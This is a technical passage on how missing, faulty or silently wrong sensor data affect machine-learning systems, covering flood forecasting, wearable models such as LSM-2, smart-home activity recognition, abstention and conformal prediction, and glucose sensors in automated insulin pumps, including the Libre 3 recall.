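Gauch and colleagues hid individual days at random, but a real outage affects the newest data first. A randomly chosen day has only a 2% chance of falling in the last week of a 365-day window, and rain from eight months ago usually matters much less to a flood than yesterday's rain. Case 3 of the emulator study is more realistic in this respect. Neither study tested an outage caused by the storm itself, such as a flood cutting power to a data centre or rain gauges. The data would then be missing not at random, with gaps concentrated on the days that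 matter most to the forecast.

Outages may also be linked. If HRES and GraphCast each failed independently on 1% of days, both would be missing on the same day about once in 27 years, but a fault in Google's download software could block all four products at once. Such a common-cause failure could also affect Google's flash-flood model for cities, which uses the same four sources, according to Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*.

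A product can also have a silent fault, meaning that it arrives on time but is wrong. For example, if a storm disables the rain gauges in a valley, the gauge-based product may show no rain there. If its embedding is 0 and the others are 0.6 and 0.8, the masked mean is 0.47, the same as if a missing product had been counted as zero. The mask cannot prevent this because it records only whether the product arrived.

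Smaller differences between weather products can also reduce accuracy. The archives of HRES and GraphCast forecasts begin only around 2012 and 2016, so Google's developers filled the earlier training years with ERA5-Land, a related reconstruction of past weather, assuming that the two kinds of data were similar enough. Konold and Schulz, commenting on *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), question this assumption. They cite their own group's work on 451 basins, which found systematic differences between ERA5-Land and HRES that can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. ECMWF also upgrades the weather model behind HRES from time to time, which can change its output even without a fault. *AIFL* (2026) describes a global river model that is trained first on ERA5-Land and then fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational forecasts, which should reduce the mismatch.

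Konold and Schulz, like both of the paper's referees, also criticise the lack of scores for flood peaks. Cohen and colleagues found that GraphCast improves the timing of the forecasts but makes them vary less, so the model may underestimate the highest flows. If GraphCast failed during a flood, the forecast's timing could therefore become less accurate and its peak could move up or down, but NSE and KGE averaged over years of mostly ordinary days would barely change.

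## Wearable and home sensors with gaps and lost devices

A smartwatch may lose half of its readings. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network at Google on 1.6 million day-long recordings from smartwatches and fitness trackers, about 40 million hours of data. Every recording had gaps, and on average 49% of the data was missing, even after the researchers discarded days with more than 80% missing.

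These gaps occurred in normal use. A watch records nothing while it charges or lies on a bedside table. Its software switches some sensors off in certain modes, such as sleep mode, to save power. Movement disturbs the optical pulse sensor, and the software deletes impossible values such as a heart rate of zero. Since people's hearts beat faster when they move, these deletions may often leave gaps when the heart rate is high.

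Channels that share hardware go missing together. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (2026) examines data from one person with epilepsy who wore a Garmin watch. Whenever the heart rate was missing, so was the time between heartbeats. When the accelerometer failed, nearly every channel went missing.

### How filled gaps can mislead a model

LSM-1, the predecessor of LSM-2, needed complete inputs, so its developers filled each gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. Suppose a wearer's heart rate is 70 beats per minute at 23:00, when the watch comes off, and 66 at 07:00, when it goes back on. The line gives 68 at 03:00, although the true rate may have been 50. After training on many such nights, a model may treat a flat heart rate during sleep as normal, or as a sign that the person sleeps without a watch.

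LSM-1's training excluded the filled-in values from the loss, but the network still received them as input, so they influenced its embedding of the whole day.

### Adaptive and Inherited Masking

LSM-2 uses a method called Adaptive and Inherited Masking, which hides real gaps from the network and adds artificial ones for it to practise on. Training works as follows:

1. **Divide the day.** Five sensors supply 26 measurements per minute, such as heart rate, step count and skin temperature. The software cuts each measurement into 10-minute pieces called tokens, which makes 26 × 144 = 3,744 tokens per day.
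2. **Mark the real gaps.** The inherited mask lists the tokens that are missing from the recording.
3. **Add artificial gaps.** The software randomly picks one of three patterns. It hides 80% of tokens at scattered positions (imitating noise), all measurements at half of the time points (a watch off the wrist), or half of the measurements for the whole day (sensors switched off).
4. **Encode the rest.** The first part of the network, the encoder, converts only the remaining tokens into embeddings.
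5. **Reconstruct.** The software inserts the same learned marker wherever a token is hidden, and the second part of the network estimates the missing readings. Only the artificial gaps count towards the training error, because the true readings are known only there.

The word "adaptive" refers to how the method solves a problem with computing speed. Processors handle recordings fastest in batches of equal size, but every recording has a different number of gaps. The software therefore removes 1,872 hidden tokens from each recording, half of the total, and makes the encoder ignore any other hidden tokens. If 1,800 tokens are missing and the artificial mask hides half of the other 1,944, then 2,772 are hidden. The software removes 1,872 of them and the encoder ignores the other 900. Because the encoder compares every token with every other, halving the number of tokens cuts the number of comparisons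 to a quarter.

After training, no artificial gaps are added. The encoder skips the real gaps, the software averages the embeddings of the available tokens, and a linear formula turns the average into a prediction.

### Small gains with ordinary gaps

Xu and colleagues tested whether the embeddings could predict self-reported high blood pressure (hypertension) and anxiety, 20 kinds of physical activity, body-mass index and age. The main baseline was LSM-1, trained on the imputed data. The table gives F1 scores for the first three tasks and correlations between predicted and true values for the other two.

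| Task | LSM-1 | LSM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| Anxiety | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| 20 activities | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| Body-mass index | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| Age | 0.728 | 0.722 |

The test recordings had natural gaps, so the new method improved predictions by at most 2% under ordinary conditions. An older type of network, trained on imputed data specifically to recognise activities, scored 0.729 on that task, far above both. So imputation can still work well when a network has enough labelled examples of the task.

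LSM-2 reconstructed hidden readings with errors 14% to 77% lower than LSM-1's. The largest improvement came when two of the 26 measurements were hidden all day. But other measurements from the same sensor usually remained, because ten of the 26 come from the optical sensor and ten from the accelerometer. *VCR* (2026), which describes a competing model, argues that no method can recover information that only the missing sensor could have provided.

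### Removing a sensor or part of the day

The advantage of LSM-2 was clearer when the researchers deliberately removed more data from the test recordings. These are F1 scores before and after the removal:

| Task and removed data | LSM-1 | LSM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, no accelerometer | 0.47 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.20 |
| Activities, one part of the day (average) | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.47 → 0.43 |
| Hypertension, no optical sensor | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.65 → 0.61 |

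LSM-2 performed well with hours of data missing, but removing the accelerometer cut its activity recognition score by more than half. Its score for anxiety fell by 11% without the accelerometer and by only 0.5% on average when any other sensor was removed. In the Garmin data, when the accelerometer failed, nearly all the other channels were lost too, so a real failure could do more harm than these tests suggest.

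Removing night-time data lowered LSM-2's scores for hypertension and anxiety by about 5%, while removing data from the morning, afternoon or evening made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the medical value of night-time signals. But their "night" ran from 20:00 to 08:00, three times as long as each of the other periods, so part of the loss may reflect the amount of data removed.

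*WavesFM* (2026) describes a model that reads a whole week of data. When the model was given only the hours from midnight to 6:00, its average score fell from 0.767 to 0.742, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This was its largest drop, but this test also used the fewest hours, 42 out of 168.

Google's later model, SensorFM, was trained on data from five million people. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, removed 60 consecutive minutes from each day and had the model fill them in. The resulting daily step count was 99.7% accurate. One hour is about 4% of a day, so counting no steps during the gap would still give about 96% of the total on average. The test does not show how accurate the count would be with half the day missing.

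### False and missing signals in a smart home

A contact sensor on a front door sends a signal only when someone opens the door. If its battery runs out, the system receives no signal, just as on a day when nobody opens the door. A shutdown can therefore be a silent fault unless the sensor also sends regular status messages.

Moore, Nugent and colleagues at Ulster University measured how such faults affect software that recognises household activities (*Impact Analysis of Erroneous Data on IoT Reliability*, 2019). They used 28 days of records from 14 sensors in the home of a 26-year-old man, fitted to objects such as doors, cups and the toilet flush. They trained three classifiers on half of the 245 recorded activities: a neural network, a decision tree, and naive Bayes, a statistical formula that treats each sensor as separate evidence. In the other half, they injected faults into one sensor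 at a time, either setting all its readings to zero to mimic a shutdown or inserting false signals.

When the front-door sensor shut down, naive Bayes missed all 18 times the man left the house, although it had recognised every one with clean data. The neural network and the decision tree failed in the same way. A carer relying on the system to report when a person with dementia went out would have received no alert.

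The decision tree's F1 score fell from 94.1% with clean data to 86.4% with shutdowns and 67.8% with false signals. A front-door sensor stuck at "open" cut the score by 75%, while faults in the washing-machine, cup and microwave sensors had no effect. The tree first checked whether the bathroom door had opened. If not, it checked the front door, and if that sensor showed "open", it predicted "leaving the house" whatever the other sensors showed. The tree ensembles that did well in MuViS-C add up the results of many trees, so an error in one tree has less influence.

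Classifiers that received only "yes" or "no" from each sensor were usually more accurate with clean data than those that received the number of signals, but faults reduced their accuracy more. With a false toilet-flush signal, naive Bayes mislabelled 22 activities as using the toilet with yes-or-no data and one with counts. The two formats used different variants of naive Bayes, which may explain part of this gap, but the neural network also lost more accuracy with yes-or-no data.

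The neural network scored 100% on clean data, so the task was probably easy. The study covers one man in one home, and its roughly 120 test activities are too few to show how often such errors would occur elsewhere.

### Losing a body-worn motion sensor

*Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) studies a system that can request better data or decline to answer. The system classifies two-second recordings of warehouse work into seven activities, such as walking, standing and pushing a cart. Three motion sensors, worn on the left side, trunk and right side of the body, each measure acceleration, rotation and the magnetic field in three directions. Boosted trees supply 90% of the classifier's final probabilities, and a convolutional neural network supplies only 10%.

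Guo and colleagues measure performance with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each activity. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Rare activities therefore count as much as common ones. About 57% of the recordings show one activity, handling goods at medium height, so a classifier that always gave this answer would be right about 57% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.10.

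The researchers trained the classifier on clean data from four people and injected faults into recordings of two others:

| Injected fault | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.696 |
| Right sensor delayed by 0.1 seconds | 0.665 |
| Packet loss (0.4 seconds of trunk data) | 0.586 |
| Moderate noise | 0.564 |
| Strong noise | 0.506 |
| Left sensor lost | 0.492 |
| Right sensor lost | 0.435 |
| Trunk sensor lost | 0.365 |

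Losing a fifth of the trunk data reduced performance a third as much as losing all of it. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another dataset, where a transformer lost 1.6 points out of 100 when scattered readings were missing and 5.6 when the sensors at one position failed.

Training with more sensors can help even if most of them are absent later. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) compares two models that describe activities when only a right-wrist sensor is available. The model trained with sensors at 15 positions ranked the correct description first in 29.8% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the model trained with the wrist sensor alone. In the river experiments, however, specialist networks were slightly better than a network that tolerated gaps.

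### Answering, requesting data or abstaining

After each recording, the system of Guo and colleagues can accept the classifier's answer, request the data from one sensor again, or abstain and hand the decision to a person or another controller. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, counting a wrong answer as 1:

- Accepting costs r, the estimated probability that the answer is wrong.
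- Requesting sensor j costs r − bⱼ + 0.10, where bⱼ is the estimated reduction in that probability and 0.10 covers energy, delay and data transfer. The system limits r − bⱼ to between 0 and 1.
- Abstaining costs 0.30.

| Error risk r | Reduction bⱼ | Accept | Request | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | accept or request |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | request |
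| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | abstain |

A statistical model estimates r from the classifier's probabilities and a quality rating for each sensor. A second model estimates bⱼ. The researchers trained it on recordings in which they repaired one faulty sensor at a time and checked whether the classifier's answer became right, became wrong or stayed the same.

Across the seven faults, accepting every answer gave an error rate of 33.0%. With the cost rule, 13.8% of accepted answers were wrong, but the system accepted only 34% of cases, requested data in 9% and abstained in 57%. Its average cost was 0.240, compared with 0.330 for always accepting and 0.300 for always abstaining. A simpler rule that abstained whenever confidence was low and never requested data had an average cost of 0.250, so most of the benefit came from abstaining. Repairing any one sensor would have corrected the answer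 in only 12.5% of cases.

The test may also overstate how useful requests are in practice. A request always returned the clean signal, but a sensor with a flat battery can't resend anything. The quality ratings came from the simulation, so they effectively reflected every fault. A real system would need a fault detector, which would miss some faults and raise some false alarms.

### Coverage and error

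An abstention threshold is the lowest confidence at which the system gives an answer. Raising it reduces coverage, the share of cases that the system answers, and usually lowers the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier handles ten cases, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.30:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
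| none | 10 | 4 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 + 4 × 0.30 = 2.2 |
| 95% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 |

The 80% threshold gives the lowest total penalty. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% adds four answers, one of them wrong, and one error carries a smaller penalty than four abstentions. Removing the threshold adds four more answers, three of them wrong.

With clean data, Guo and colleagues found an error rate of 2.8% when the system answered only the 10% of cases it was most confident about, 8.3% when it answered the most confident half, and 23.2% when it answered every case. About 38% of answers in the less confident half were therefore wrong.

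### Confidence when inputs are faulty

Confidence thresholds help only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. This remained broadly true under faults in the warehouse study, where the simple confidence rule cut the error rate among accepted answers from 33.0% to 14.7%. But the researchers set the threshold using the same kinds of fault, at the same severities, as in the test, so the result does not show how well the rule would work with an unfamiliar fault.

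The overall error rate of 13.8% is also not a reliable guide for an operator who needs to detect when workers are standing still or handling goods at a low height. When a worker was standing still, the cost-based system requested data or abstained in 83.9% of cases. It accepted an answer in the other 16.1%, and all of those answers were wrong. When a worker was handling goods at a low height, 78% of accepted answers were wrong.

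### Answer sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, or with a range if the output is a number. It uses separate cases with known answers, called calibration data, to decide how large the set must be.

For a classifier, the software gives each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold q. It then includes every class k whose probability pₖ satisfies

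1 − pₖ ≤ q

If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. Probabilities of 45% for standing, 30% for walking and 15% for pushing a cart would give the set {standing, walking}. A system could abstain whenever the set contains more than one class.

The set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the classifier is. This guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistical properties. Data from a newly broken sensor violate this condition if the calibration data contain no such faults.

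In the warehouse study, the sets contained the correct activity in 92.9% of clean test cases and averaged 1.8 activities. The standard guarantee did not strictly apply because Guo and colleagues used the same data to adjust the classifier's probabilities and set the threshold. The system did not use these sets to choose its actions.

### Guarantees when data are missing

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that the overall coverage guarantee still holds after imputation, whatever causes the gaps, as long as the calibration and new cases remain exchangeable. But the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of cases are complete and their prediction sets contain the true value 96% of the time, the sets for the other 20% may contain it just 66% of the time and overall coverage will still be 90%.

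When sensor data are missing, an estimate needs a wider range to stay reliable. Suppose a watch estimates energy use with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 unit. Losing the accelerometer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 units. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, so a 90% range grows from ±1.64 to ±3.68 units. If the software kept using ±1.64, the range would contain the true value only about 54% of the time.

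*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) reports a similar loss in neural networks that identify digits from an image and a recording of the spoken digit. With a single threshold, the networks' sets of candidate digits contained the correct one 89% of the time when both inputs were present, but only 67% when one was removed. A modified network with a separate threshold for each combination of inputs restored this to 89%, but the sets then contained an average of 5.65 of the ten digits instead of 1.79, which was often too vague to act on.

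The single threshold produced correct sets in 74% of all cases, below its 90% target. It was probably calibrated on complete inputs, because calibrating it on the same mixture of complete and incomplete cases should have given about 90% overall. On a dataset of emotions in video, the single threshold erred in the other direction, and its sets were right 94% of the time with inputs missing and 88% with all inputs present.

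Setting a separate threshold for each combination of working sensors requires enough calibration data for every combination. Moayedikia recommends about 100 cases for each. Five sensors have 31 combinations with at least one sensor working, which would require about 3,100 cases, but 26 measurements have about 67 million combinations. Zaffran and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding data in the calibration cases. If a new case has no heart rate, the software removes heart rate from the calibration cases before it sets the threshold.

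They tested this with a neural network that predicted blood platelet levels from the records of 28,855 severely injured patients, which had real gaps. For every combination of missing measurements they examined, the method came closer to the 90% target than ordinary conformal prediction, and its ranges were narrower on average. However, its guarantee for each combination assumes that data are missing completely at random, which is often untrue of wearables. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to data missing for other reasons by giving the calibration cases different weights, but these weights must be estimated from data.

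In November 2026, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, set out what can be guaranteed without filling the gaps, for three situations:

- Whenever one particular measurement is missing, the 90% guarantee can hold exactly. But it is an average over cases that may have other gaps too, so it could still fail when heart rate and movement are missing together.
- For a combination of gaps that appears in the calibration data, the guarantee can also hold exactly.
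- For a combination that does not appear there, the guarantee is only approximate. The possible shortfall depends on how well the method can represent the new combination using what it has learned from others.

These guarantees do not cover silent faults. If a front-door sensor sticks at "open", the software still applies the threshold for complete data, and the resulting set may contain only "leaving the house" while the resident is asleep.

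## Glucose sensors and automated insulin delivery

A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that sits on the arm and measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. Its readings can change a drug dose within minutes. People with type 1 diabetes depend on these readings because their bodies produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They have to supply it themselves, and a wrong dose can leave their glucose too high or too low. Cinar and Maleshkova (2025), in *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes*, give the usual limits as more than 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for high glucose (hyperglycaemia) and 70 mg/dL or less for low glucose (hypoglycaemia). Hypoglycaemia can cause dizziness, coma or death.

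### From a reading to a dose

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor, a controller and a pump in a loop. The sensor sends a reading every few minutes. The controller, a program on the pump or a phone, predicts future glucose levels and calculates how much insulin to give. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin, and later readings show its effect. The pump can give insulin as a slow background supply (basal insulin) or as a single larger dose (a bolus) for a meal or to correct a high reading.

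In July 2026 the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES) compared five such systems. All five adjust basal insulin every five minutes. Tandem's pumps predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, Omnipod 5 predicts it 60 minutes ahead, and twiist predicts it six hours ahead. Users still report their meals, in grams of carbohydrate on four of the systems and as "usual", "more" or "less" on the iLet.

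A much simplified controller could set the basal rate u with the formula

u = b · (1 + (G − 110)/40), kept between 0 and 4b

Here G is the sensor reading in mg/dL, b is the user's normal basal rate and 110 is the target. If b is 1 unit per hour, a reading of 110 gives 1 unit per hour, a reading of 190 gives 3, and a reading of 70 or less stops delivery.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On 24 November 2025 Abbott (2025) warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. It traced the fault to one of several production lines, which had supplied about 3 million sensors to the US. Abbott estimated that half of these had already expired or been used up. Recall Atlas' *Abbott Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls Lingo Biosensor App* (2026), a page copied from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records, also lists this recall and gives the cause as a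 manufacturing problem that may let carbon build up in the sensor.

The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. An earlier FDA alert listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November 2025. Abbott says these are worldwide totals and that 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the US, so dividing 860 by 3 million US sensors would not give an injury rate. Abbott calls the events "potentially associated" with the fault, so the sensor may not have caused all of them.

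This was a sensor failure in the field. None of the notices attributes the harm to a neural network.

The opposite error had led to a smaller recall a year earlier. In September 2024, the FDA announced that certain Libre 3 sensors might give falsely high readings, with two reported injuries (ACP, 2024). Such readings can lead users to take too much insulin, which can cause severe hypoglycaemia.

### How a falsely low reading reduces insulin

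Suppose a person's true glucose is 190 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 70. The person is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and calculates the bolus with a common formula:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ 10 + (glucose − 110) ÷ 40

The dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units with the true value, but 6 − 1 = 5 units with the false one. A reading of 70 also counts as hypoglycaemia, so the person may eat too much carbohydrate to treat it, which raises glucose further, or skip or delay the insulin. The FDA lists these mistakes in its recall notice.

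An automatic controller makes the equivalent mistake without human confirmation. If the sensor falsely reads 70 when the true reading is 190, the simplified controller delivers no insulin instead of 3 units an hour. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5, warns in its user guide that falsely low readings can cause a long suspension of insulin, leading to hyperglycaemia, diabetic ketoacidosis or death. In ketoacidosis, the body breaks down fat because it lacks insulin, and acids build up in the blood.

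The loop can also hide the error. If the sensor always reads 120 mg/dL too low, glucose rises while the pump is off, and the displayed value climbs from 70 to the target of 110. The controller then returns to the normal basal rate, although the true level is 230. The greenhouse thermostat with a faulty thermometer behaved in the same way. If the sensor sticks at 60, the displayed value never rises and the pump stays off.

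The insulin shortage gets worse when the system also uses the sensor reading to calculate meal doses. On the MiniMed 780G, the bolus calculation automatically uses the sensor value, and the user cannot change the suggested dose. A sensor that reads too low therefore reduces both the basal insulin and the meal dose. ADCES advises pump users to check for ketones when glucose stays above about 300 mg/dL for two hours without explanation, but at that level a person whose sensor reads 120 mg/dL too low would see only 180 mg/dL.

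### Whether automated pumps were affected

The FDA describes only wrong decisions made by people, but European notices show that the recall also covered sensors used in automated systems. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, stated that people used the recalled sensors either with Abbott's own app or with mylife CamAPS FX, the app that controls the YpsoPump insulin pump in a partly automated loop. Abbott told French customers in its letter *Avis de sécurité urgent* (2025) that within this loop the malfunction affected only the Libre 3, not the Libre 3 Plus. According to the Luxembourg government's *Safety notice*, patients received warnings through the CamAPS FX app as well as Abbott's.

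In the US, Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* told users of automated insulin delivery systems where to look up their sensor's serial number. These documents show that some pumps could have acted on falsely low readings. They do not report how many of the injured people used such a pump, or how much of the harm resulted from automatic decisions.

A similar fault could now affect more pumps. Close Concerns' *Insulet launches enhanced Omnipod 5 algorithm with 100 mg/dL target* reports that Omnipod 5 became compatible with the Libre 3 Plus in the US. This happened after the recall. By July 2026, ADCES listed the sensor as compatible with Tandem's t:slim X2, Omnipod 5, twiist and iLet. A fault on one production line could therefore lead to a common-cause failure across four brands with otherwise separate controllers.

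### What pumps do when the signal disappears

A lost signal is a declared fault, and the systems have fallback modes for it. The table summarises the ADCES comparison.

| System | When the fallback starts | What the pump does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | no sensor data for 20 minutes | gives a basal rate set by the algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose | full automation returns with the data |
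| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | no sensor data for 20 minutes | gives the basal rates programmed by the user, with no automatic corrections | automation returns with the data |
| twiist | no sensor data for more than 15 minutes | changes to programmed basal rates within 30 minutes | automation returns with the data |
| iLet | loss of contact with the sensor | asks for finger-prick readings and continues to automate all doses | after 72 hours, insulin stops until the sensor reconnects |
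| MiniMed 780G | lost data, doubtful sensor accuracy, or insulin delivery at its limit | gives a basal rate set by the algorithm, with no automatic corrections | without a finger-prick reading before a countdown ends, the pump changes to manual mode |

When Omnipod 5, Tandem and twiist lose the glucose signal, they fall back on delivering basal insulin at a fixed rate. This rate does not change if glucose rises after a meal, so the user has to measure and correct their glucose. The rate can also be too high if glucose was already falling when the signal was lost.

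The iLet keeps more of its automation when sensor readings are missing by using finger-prick measurements instead, but the user must enter them. It also has no manual mode, because users never programme basal rates into it. After 72 hours without a sensor, they need another way to take insulin, and ADCES advises them to carry a glucose meter and have a backup plan. The iLet displays recent insulin doses, which can help users work out injections.

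### Why a timer does not catch a wrong reading

The rule for a lost signal measures only the time since the last reading. If a sensor sends a value every five minutes, the timer never reaches a 20-minute limit, whether the value is 70 or 190. A faulty sensor worn for 15 days could send 4,320 readings in a row without triggering the fallback mode.

Some systems have other rules that can react to the consequences of a wrong reading. Omnipod 5 also enters its limited mode after a long suspension of insulin, and an alarm tells the user to check their blood glucose. If a sensor sticks at 60 mg/dL, this rule eventually restores a basal supply. But full automation resumes when the user clears the alarm, so the rule protects users only if they measure their glucose first and act on a mismatch. A milder error may not trigger the rule. With a true level of 200 mg/dL and a reading of 130 mg/dL, the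 simplified controller gives 1.5 units an hour instead of 3.25 and never suspends delivery.

Upper limits on the insulin dose protect mainly against falsely high readings. Omnipod 5 never raises basal insulin above four times its normal rate, which restricts how much it can overdose a user. A falsely low reading pushes the dose towards zero, which an upper limit can't prevent.

The most direct check is an independent measurement. Abbott and Insulet both tell users to take a finger-prick reading when the sensor's values do not match their symptoms. This relies on users noticing symptoms and trusting them over the display. The controller could also compare the reading with a prediction based on recent meals and insulin, using the residual methods described earlier for finding a faulty sensor. A reading that stays at 60 for hours without any insulin should be treated as suspect. But meals that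 users forget to report, exercise and illness all change glucose too, so a strict check would raise many false alarms.

### When gap filling and alarms cause harm

Software can turn a harmless gap in sensor readings into a wrong value. The FDA describes a defect in version 7.9 of the software for Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps. When the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the pump calculated the trend across the gap incorrectly. According to Consumer Recalls USA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*, the pump could then deliver too little or too much insulin. A declared fault, the missing readings, had led to a silent one, the incorrect trend. The largest number that fits in one byte is 255, so the software may have stored higher values incorrectly, though this is only a guess.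 The described defect did not involve a neural network.

A false alarm can also harm users if the system responds by stopping treatment. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detect blockages in insulin flow. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. The blockage detector failed rather than the glucose sensor, but users received too little insulin, as they would after a falsely low glucose reading.

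Suspending delivery is sensible when a blockage is real, since the insulin would not reach the body anyway. Suspending it after a false alarm is harmful, especially at night, when a sleeping user may take hours to respond. Designers who make the detector more sensitive therefore have to weigh the insulin lost to false alarms against the extra blockages found.

### Phone apps and their servers

A glucose sensor can keep working while its user sees no readings. On 13 October 2026 the Chinese company Sinocare warned Russian users of its iCan glucose monitors that its apps might fail and that new sensors might not connect. It blamed technical problems at a service supplier and advised users to keep their current sensors on and measure glucose with an ordinary meter, according to Kommersant's *У пациентов с диабетом возникли проблемы с датчиками систем мониторинга глюкозы* (2026).

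Another Russian outlet pointed out that iCan stores its cloud data on Yandex servers, and drones had attacked three Yandex data centres in the preceding days. This is a plausible explanation, but Sinocare's warning did not confirm it. In April the Russian government had added glucose monitors to a list of services that should keep working during restrictions on mobile internet. This exemption can keep the connection open but does not help if the supplier's own service is down.

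A recall of Abbott's Lingo app, dated 2 December 2026 and copied from the FDA's database by Recall Atlas, concerns a security weakness and "extended signal loss", in which the sensor loses its connection to the app and does not reconnect. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. An earlier recall, in January 2024, concerned similar signal loss in the Libre 3 app on phones with Android 13, which could stop users from receiving readings and alarms.

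The app can detect a lost signal, but the user may not notice. Someone who relies on a low-glucose alarm to wake them hears nothing either on a normal night or when the app has lost the sensor and gives no warning. As with the contact sensor on a front door, silence is ambiguous unless the app sounds a separate alarm when the signal stops.

### Neural networks as insulin controllers

Researchers have begun to test neural networks in the controller itself. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a 20-hour test in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel and used two experimental systems, one with a neural network and one without. Glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the neural network and 87% with the other controller. The neural network needed about a sixth of the computation, which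 would make it easier to run on a small pump.

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* is a later pilot trial of an even smaller network, called AIDANET. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports results from six adults who spent seven days with their usual treatment and seven with AIDANET in everyday life:

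| Measure | Usual treatment | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 168.0 | 161.3 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

There were no serious adverse events. The differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and six people are too few to show whether AIDANET improves on usual treatment. The researchers designed the system to work without meal announcements, but for one day each they also let participants count carbohydrates or use a simpler bolus option.

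Neither trial reports a test with faulty sensors, so the results provide almost no evidence about safety under such faults. Both trials were also short, with 12.5 days of total use in one (15 people for 20 hours) and 42 days in the other (six people for a week). If serious events were independent and happened on average once every 14 days of use, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 42 days. A fault that affects one user in a thousand would very probably not have appeared in either trial.

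A more informative trial could start in a simulator, where researchers can feed a falsely low reading to a neural controller and a conventional one without endangering anyone. They could then compare how much insulin each withholds and how long each takes to raise an alarm. Both would probably withhold insulin, because the fault is in their input. The neural controller might also respond unpredictably to combinations of readings, meals and doses that were absent from its training data.

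### Filling gaps in glucose records

Gaps are common in glucose data. Cinar and Maleshkova combined 15 datasets with 2,510 people, including DCLP3 and PEDAP, two trials of automated insulin delivery. Judging by their counts, about 14% of the five-minute readings are missing in DCLP3 and about 15% in PEDAP. Researchers often fill such gaps before studying the records or adjusting pump settings.

Several earlier comparisons found that simple ways of filling gaps in glucose data worked better than neural networks. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *The Stationarity Bias*, argue that such tests are misleading because they hide readings at random. Glucose is stable for long periods, so many of the hidden readings are easy to estimate. They compared 12 methods, eight of them learned models and four simple rules, in three situations:

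- **Stable periods.** They hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the readings, mostly in 30-minute stretches. Glucose had to stay between 70 and 140 mg/dL and vary by less than 25, with no meal or bolus in that half hour or the hour before.
- **After meals.** They hid 3.5 to 4 hours around the highest glucose level after a meal, for one to three meals in a record.
- **Low glucose.** They hid one hour around a fall below 70 mg/dL.

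The first two tests used data from PEDAP, a trial with 102 young children, and from 100 simulated adults. The third used simulated adults who overestimated their meals by 20% to 30% and so received too much insulin. The models received past and later glucose readings, meal and insulin records, and the time of day. To make the training gaps realistic, the researchers copied the timing and length of gaps in two clinical trials. Many of these gaps lasted about two hours, the time a new sensor needs to warm up.

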